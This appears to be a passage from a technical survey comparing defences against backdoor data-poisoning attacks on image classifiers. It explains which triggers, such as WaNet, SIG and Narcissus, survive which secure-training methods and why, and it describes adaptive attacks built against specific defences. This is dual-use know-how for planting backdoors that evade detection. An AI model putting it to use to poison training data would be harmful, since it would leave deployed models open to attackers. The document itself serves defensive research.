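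Abad and colleagues kept every defence at the default settings in its published code. This is realistic for a defender who cannot tune against an unknown attack, but it puts procedures whose defaults were chosen for CIFAR-10 at a disadvantage, and they accept that they probably underestimated several defences. The table gives averages over networks and attacks, with accuracy first and attack success second.

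| Procedure | CIFAR-100, unpoisoned: accuracy | CIFAR-100, 0.5% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | CIFAR-100, 20% poisoned | ImageNet-1K, unpoisoned: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | 44.1% | 48.0% / 30.4% | 46.4% / 13.2% | 40.6% / 37.8% | 31.2% | 30.5% / 58.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.6% / 34.3% | 62.2% / 22.0% | 60.5% / 20.7% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
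| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% / 26.7% | 53.3% / 17.9% | 48.4% / 17.5% | 14.7% | 14.4% / 11.0% |

Undefended models averaged 79.9% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K. CBD therefore lost about 36 points on clean CIFAR-100, and Trap and Replace lost about 25. In the original tests on clean CIFAR-10, CBD had lost 0.2 points and Trap and Replace had lost six. PDB lost the least of the three, at eight points, but it left attack success between about 21% and 37%. On MNIST, PDB had reached about 99% accuracy with attack success below 10%.

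These averages leave out any combination of network and attack on which the defence crashed or ran out of time, so neighbouring cells do not always cover the same runs. This may be why CBD looks more accurate on slightly poisoned data than on clean data.

ABL's results are the strangest. On unpoisoned data, its accuracy was 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.7% on ImageNet-1K, practically the same as without a defence. With 0.5% poisoning, accuracy fell to 70.0% on CIFAR-100 and to 0.2% on ImageNet-1K. ABL is designed to isolate and unlearn 1% of the images whether or not the data set is poisoned, and altering one image in 200 seems unlikely to cause such a large drop on ImageNet-1K. More likely, the unlearning step did not run, or had no effect, on the unpoisoned sets. If so, these figures are not evidence that ABL is harmless on clean data, and they do not contradict the 17-point loss that Wang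 and colleagues measured on clean CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet-1K, most of the 15 defences that finished either left the backdoor in place or destroyed the model's accuracy. With 1,000 classes, a model that assigns every image to the same class is right 0.1% of the time, and this was ABL's accuracy at poisoning rates of 1% and above. The attack success rate of such a model is uninformative, because it is 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise. ABL's average attack success rates of 0%, 33.3% and 100% at successive poisoning rates probably reflect the share of collapsed models that predicted only the target class.

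The exception was Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the data before training begins. On ImageNet-1K, the largest data set, it kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success at or below 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, the middle-sized one, its accuracy was between 9% and 13%, which made it one of the worst defences there. A defender with ImageNet-sized data who relied on the CIFAR-100 ranking would therefore have rejected the only method that worked.

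### Vision transformers

Researchers developed nearly all these procedures on convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer. Abad and colleagues included one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and three convolutional networks.

On MNIST, many defences that preserved the convolutional networks' accuracy considerably lowered the transformer's. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with about 63% accuracy. On the transformer, accuracy stayed relatively high, but attack success was still about 51%. Trap and Replace depends on cutting the network at the right layer, and on a transformer, a cut chosen for a convolutional network may leave part of the backdoor in the layers the defender keeps.

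These transformer results may not describe training from scratch. The undefended ViT-B/16 reached 91.09% on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, at least 12 points above the other networks. Transformers of this size seldom come near that figure with only 50,000 training images, so the model was probably pretrained on a larger dataset. Such a model can already recognise most objects before it sees any poison, whereas procedures such as ABL and CBD rely on a network learning the trigger before the objects.

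## Which triggers survive secure training, and why

Secure training depends on assumptions about how poisoned images differ from benign ones. A procedure may rely on the assumption that a network learns poisoned images sooner, that their labels look wrong, that altering them changes their features, or that there are enough of them to stand out. A BadNets patch on 10% of the images, with false labels, fits all four assumptions. Overlays, warps, input-aware patterns and clean-label triggers can each violate at least one.

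The table combines attack success rates from two comparisons that used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. The first figure in each cell comes from Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison of HARVEY with older procedures. The second comes from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the paper on Trapping and Removing. A dash means the comparison has no result for that cell.

| Trigger | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD |
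|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% / 0.7% | 14.7% / 3.1% | 0.0% / – | 1.5% / 2.1% |
| Blend | 6.6% / 7.0% | 99.9% / 3.8% | 55.5% / – | 5.8% / 15.3% |
| WaNet | 55.8% / 19.9% | 15.3% / 0.1% | 99.7% / – | 32.7% / 79.7% |
| IAB | 6.3% / 94.2% | 83.2% / 17.6% | 22.0% / – | 69.1% / 33.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.8% / 2.7% | 100% / 14.9% | 0.3% / – | 0.2% / 1.7% |
| SIG | – / 5.6% | – / 1.6% | – / – | – / 16.7% |
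| Narcissus | – / 41.7% | – / 73.6% | – / – | – / 24.8% |

The two comparisons largely agree about the patch trigger but not about the harder triggers. ABL does worst against WaNet in the first comparison and against IAB in the second, while the reverse is true for CBD. A high attack success rate shows that a trigger can survive a procedure, but not which of the procedure's assumptions failed. To find that out, researchers have to count the poisoned images the procedure caught, or change one part of the procedure and rerun the same attack.

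### Triggers that a network learns slowly

ABL and CBD both work only if the network learns the trigger before it learns most benign images. WaNet's attack success rate was 55.81% against ABL and 32.73% against CBD. Zhao and Wressnegger say that the right loss threshold for ABL depends on how fast the network learns the trigger. A threshold that is too low does not suppress the backdoor well, and one that is too high also hinders learning from benign images. WaNet may survive because the network learns its trigger slowly, but this is an inference, since they do not report how many warped images ABL isolated.

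WaNet could be slow to learn because its warp is slight and spreads over the whole image, and because the attack usually includes correctly labelled cover samples. In the tests of Trapping and Removing, WaNet added cover samples equal to 20% of the training set, and IAB added 10%. Cover samples teach the network to respond only to the attacker's exact warp or pattern.

The same tests give firmer evidence that some triggers are harder to contain in the shortcut that the defender later deletes. When the researchers left out the loss term that keeps the two branches' features apart, attack success stayed at 0.00% for BadNets and Blend, but rose from 1.33% to 82.81% for WaNet, from 1.06% to 65.13% for IAB, and from 0.00% to 73.37% for SIG. The rest of the training was the same, so the difference must come from the attacks. The researchers attribute it to the shortcut taking longer to learn a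 complex trigger, which gives the main network time to learn it too. The experiment does not separate the effect of WaNet's warp from that of the cover samples.

SIG seems difficult for another reason. During the first few epochs, the gradient from SIG images grew to more than 1,000 times as large in the shortcut as in the main branch, compared with more than 20 times for BadNets. For benign images, the two stayed about equal. The shortcut can therefore learn the stripes early, but it doesn't reliably retain them. Every striped image really is an airplane, so the stripes compete with wings and sky as predictors of the label. Consistent with this, SIG's success rate rose again when the researchers made the two branches' predictions differ more strongly.

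The speed assumption can also fail when the benign task is too easy. On German traffic signs, Blend succeeded 97.19% of the time against CBD with the small WideResNet-16-1. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the simplicity of the signs, which leaves little contrast between a poisoned first network and a benign one. Network size also matters. On the same signs, IAB succeeded 99.36% of the time against CBD with a ResNet-18, but 0.00% with the WideResNet-16-1. Whether a trigger is slow to learn therefore depends on the network and the data set.

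### Poisoned images whose labels look right

DBD and ASD flag images as suspect when their labels do not match the features the network extracts. A clean-label attack creates no such mismatch unless the attacker also disguises the image's content, as the label-consistent attack does.

That disguise makes the outcome hard to predict. In the HARVEY comparison, the label-consistent attack succeeded 100% of the time against DBD. A year earlier, *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) had reported 1.47% for the same attack, network and data set. Both tests altered half of the target class. The later paper reports that DBD removed the labels of 50.46% of the poisoned images, which is no better than chance. But it gives exactly the same percentage for two very different networks, so at least one is probably a copying error. If DBD failed to separate the poisoned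 images from the clean ones, that would explain the 100% success rate, but these results don't establish that it did.

SIG was fairly easy to stop on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the paper on Trapping and Removing reports attack success rates of 97.61% against ABL, 75.57% against DBD, 99.07% against CBD and 77.44% against ASD. Class size may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a clean-label attacker can poison at most 1% of the data. ABL isolates 1% of the data, so its isolated set could be all poison only if the attacker poisoned the entire target class and ABL found every poisoned image.

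Narcissus is even harder to defend against because its pattern already moves an image towards the target class in feature space. When a network sees the pattern on a real airplane, it can learn the pattern as a strong airplane feature. The label is correct, the image lies among other airplanes in feature space, and learning the trigger doesn't conflict with learning the class, so defences that look for a contradiction won't detect it. Suppressing the pattern may also suppress useful airplane features.

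The results fit this account but do not prove it. Narcissus succeeded 73.58% of the time against DBD and 92.23% against ASD. ABL reduced its success rate to 41.73%, but benign accuracy fell from 94.21% to 72.53%. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that the defences against which Narcissus succeeded least often left the model unusable, with accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace offered a better compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether the surviving backdoor used the same features as real members of the target class.

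Even among clean-label triggers, a defense that stops one may not stop another. ESTI, a 2025 procedure, starts from a clean sample equal to 1% of the training data. It reduced the attack success rate of Narcissus to 0.00% on CIFAR-10 but left that of SIG at 92.32%, whereas Trapping and Removing stopped both attacks.

### Triggers that survive image alterations

D-ST relies on the assumption that rotating and shifting an image changes its features more if the image is poisoned. In the HARVEY comparison on CIFAR-10, D-ST detected 99.98% of the patched images but only 23.62% of the warped ones, and the warping attack, WaNet, then succeeded 99.72% of the time.

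This failure looks worse than it is because the trusted group was too large. D-ST should trust the least sensitive 20% of the images, but according to the 2024 paper by Zhao and Wressnegger, which reports identical scores for this test, the group contained 91.90% of them. About 4,050 images were outside it, so even a perfect ranking would have left some 950 of the 5,000 poisoned images inside. The ranking was poor but better than chance, since 29% of the images outside the group were poisoned, about three times the share in the whole data set.

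Traffic signs provide a cleaner test because the trusted group had the intended size. Its poisoning rate was 10%, the same as in the whole data set, so sensitivity to rotation separated warped images from benign ones no better than a random draw. WaNet succeeded 67.26% of the time. The split may have failed because the network did not learn the warp in D-ST's two epochs of preparation, or because a rotated warp still acts as a trigger.

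An overlay trigger can survive with far fewer detection mistakes. Under Blend on CIFAR-10, D-ST caught 98.59% of the poisoned images, yet the attack succeeded 55.48% of the time. About 71 of the roughly 16,200 images in the trusted group (0.44%) were poisoned, which may have been enough to plant the backdoor. Alternatively, the feature extractor may have learned the overlay without labels, because an overlay survives cropping.

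On Tiny-ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger used random noise as the overlay for Blend. D-ST caught only 3.42% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 97.63% of the time. Random noise looks much the same after a rotation, which may be why D-ST missed so many of the images.

Other alterations can reverse the signal. In 2024, Zhao and Wressnegger applied RandAugment, a standard set of strong random alterations, and picked out the images with a high loss afterwards. Warped images made up 19.81% of this group, twice their share of the data, while images with the Trojan patch made up only 1.01%. By this measure, images with the patch were more stable than benign images, whereas D-ST relies on triggers being less stable. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different things at different stages of training, but a defender cannot assume that poisoned images are always the more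 sensitive ones.

### Combining a rough split with adversarial training

The 2024 work from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) acknowledges that no single signal separates every trigger. It sorts triggers into two groups by how poisoned images respond to adversarial perturbations, small changes an algorithm chooses to mislead the network. Category A, the easily separable triggers, contains BadNets, Trojan, the label-consistent attack and IAB. Category B, the hardly separable triggers, contains Blend, WaNet and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image.

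A Category A trigger is so strong that a tiny change to the pixels cannot overturn the prediction. A Category B trigger is faint, so the same change destroys it, and the poisoned image behaves like a benign one. The method, A-ABL, deals with the two categories in separate steps and needs no clean images:

1. It trains a network normally for 20 epochs on all the data.
2. It perturbs every training image in five steps, changing each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255. Images that still have a low loss are the robust ones, and A-ABL discards them. Otsu's method, which finds the cut that best divides a set of numbers into two groups, sets the threshold.
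3. It trains a new network on the remaining images by adversarial training, which perturbs each image during training and keeps its given label.

The last step minimises

average over the remaining images of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than 8/255

Here x is the image, y its given label, δ the perturbation and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. If the network relies on a faint overlay, that perturbation can hide it, so the network learns to use features that are harder to hide.

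This table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each of the last three columns shows benign accuracy and attack success.

| Attack | Poisoning rate after the split | Split, then ordinary training | Adversarial training on all data | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 93.26% / 4.53% | 83.72% / 100% | 83.59% / 1.26% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 93.82% / 1.56% | 83.59% / 100% | 83.32% / 1.44% |
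| Label-consistent | 0.00% | 93.70% / 0.63% | 84.74% / 99.97% | 83.98% / 0.59% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 93.19% / 99.93% | 83.76% / 99.83% | 83.51% / 6.88% |
| Blend | 10.04% | 93.79% / 99.95% | 82.81% / 3.37% | 82.68% / 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 93.87% / 100% | 83.46% / 7.57% | 82.89% / 4.94% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 93.39% / 98.60% | 81.83% / 3.61% | 80.34% / 3.31% |

Each step fails against the triggers that the other handles. The split removes almost no Category B images, while adversarial training alone leaves patches fully effective. Together, the two steps average 82.90% accuracy and 3.00% attack success. At that accuracy, classification errors alone would produce an attack success rate of about 1.9%, so BadNets, Trojan and the label-consistent attack no longer work, but IAB and SSBA probably still have a slight effect.

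The explanation for Category B has better support than most in this field. Zhao and Wressnegger varied the size of the perturbation in adversarial training and kept everything else the same. Blend and WaNet began to weaken at 2/255 and stopped working at 8/255, while the patches still worked at 8/255. After D-ST's failed split, adversarial training on its trusted images also reduced WaNet's success rate from 99.72% to 2.68%, with 80.04% accuracy.

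However, A-ABL substantially lowers benign accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it reached 83.77%, compared with 93.87% for ordinary training in the HARVEY paper. The loss was about 11 points on traffic signs and 17 on Tiny-ImageNet. Nearly all of it comes from adversarial training, which reached 83.47% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 without the split. Adversarial training also helps the model withstand some attacks unrelated to backdoors. In the seven poisoned tests, the model correctly classified about 47% of test images that an adversary had perturbed. A-ABL makes sense for a developer who wants that protection anyway, but it sacrifices a lot of accuracy if the only goal is to remove a backdoor.

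A trigger's category also does not indicate how difficult it is for other procedures. IAB is in the easy category, yet it defeated ABL, DBD or CBD in several of the tests above. A trigger can also be separable without being visible. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as hidden in the pixels but not in the network's features.

### When only a few images are poisoned

At low poisoning rates, even images with an ordinary patch can become hard to distinguish from benign ones by their training loss. Zhao and Wressnegger trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch and followed the loss for 20 epochs. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the loss fell clearly faster on patched images than on benign ones, but at 1% the gap disappeared. A batch of 200 images contains about 20 patched images at the 10% rate but only about two at 1%, so the network trains on far fewer patched images in each epoch.

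One advantage of A-ABL's split is that the gap under adversarial perturbation persisted at a 1% poisoning rate. At that rate, the full method kept the success rates of all six attacks tested between 1.39% and 4.33%, with benign accuracy of 83% to 84%. At a 20% poisoning rate, it still worked against most triggers, but WaNet, which altered 60% of the training images including cover samples, succeeded 14.28% of the time, and accuracy fell to 72.17%.

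Small numbers also make a detector's mistakes more serious. For N training images of which P are poisoned, a detector that has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of the benign images has

precision = rP / [ rP + f(N − P) ]

If a detector catches every poisoned image in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, its precision is 92% with 5,000 poisoned images but only 9% with 50, a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Discarding the flagged images removes only 1% of the benign data in either case, but at the lower poisoning rate, a defender who unlearns them, as ABL does, would mostly be unlearning correct labels.

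Using fewer poisoned images also weakens an attack, but the size of the effect depends on the trigger. After A-ABL's split, about 54 patched images remained for BadNets, and ordinary training on the remaining data gave an attack success rate of 4.53%. About 130 remained for IAB, which succeeded 99.93% of the time. Clean-label attacks also differ. The paper on Trapping and Removing reports that, with a tenth of the target class (500 images) altered and no defence, SIG succeeded 48.18% of the time and the label-consistent attack 1.78%. Narcissus needs far fewer images than either.

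Evidence on poisoning rates below 1% is sparse. At 0.3%, Guo and colleagues found that ABL isolated almost none of the patched images, but DBD still removed the labels of nearly all of them. Zhao and Wressnegger tested adversarial training alone at rates down to 0.1% and found that it can suppress even patch triggers when the rate is low enough. They did not test the full A-ABL method below 1%.

The broadest figures at a 0.5% poisoning rate come from Abad and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, average attack success against CBD and PDB was higher at 0.5% than at 5%, and higher still at 1%, where it reached 46.0% against CBD and 36.7% against PDB. These averages include Narcissus at the two lower rates but not at 5%, because it is a clean-label attack and such attacks cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100. The difference may therefore come from that one trigger rather than from the lower poisoning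 rates.

### Attacks designed against the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses a trigger to break an assumption behind the defence. DBD's designers tested their defence against a trigger meant to make poisoned images cluster together even when the network learns without labels. They gave the attacker the whole benign data set and the structure of the defender's network, and let the trigger cover the entire image. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time against DBD, which kept 93.21% accuracy.

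Trapping and Removing reports three such tests on CIFAR-10. The first trigger was meant to slow down learning, the second to keep the shortcut from absorbing the backdoor, and the third to make poisoned images resemble benign ones in feature space. Their success rates were 0%, 0.01% and 1.90% with the defence, and between 81% and 99.99% without it. Accuracy with the defence was between 90% and 94.5%.

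Both groups say these attacks fail because the attacker tunes the trigger on one trained network, and the trigger loses its special property when the defender trains another from new random weights. The researchers saw this happen in the second test of Trapping and Removing, where the shortcut still absorbed the poisoned images first, so the defense's assumption held in the network the defender trained.

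Such a test shows only that one way of building the trigger does not transfer to a newly trained network. The defence's assumption still held in the defended run, so the test does not show that the defence would work if the assumption failed. Gao and colleagues' test of ASD, which used a trigger tuned on a different network, probably has the same weakness. A more informative test would first confirm that the trigger keeps its intended property across several fresh training runs, then measure attack success.

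HARVEY's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on a tuned trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger replaced some benign training images with copies of a single airplane picture, so that the reference network had something easy to learn besides the poison. More benign images then ended up among the suspects, and accuracy fell to between 88.12% and 92.34% over six attacks and two target classes, one to five points below the results without the copies. The highest attack success rate was 2.57%, for WaNet.

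Weakening the assumption lowered accuracy, but the backdoor still failed. Some of the lost accuracy comes from having fewer distinct benign images, though the results do not show how much. A defender can also easily find and delete exact copies, so a subtler version would be a harder test.

The designers of the defences ran all of these tests, and they have little reason to try other attacks once one fails. Abad and colleagues found adaptive attacks in about 55% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences, but their own experiments included none aimed at a particular defence. The most nearly independent tests used attacks that other researchers built to evade defences in general, such as the overlay with cover samples that evaded ABL's isolation step and the clean-image attacks that succeeded against ASD and PIPD. Researchers proposing rival defences ran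 these tests, so the results may make the defences look weaker than they are, but the attacks did far more damage than any of the designers' own adaptive attacks.
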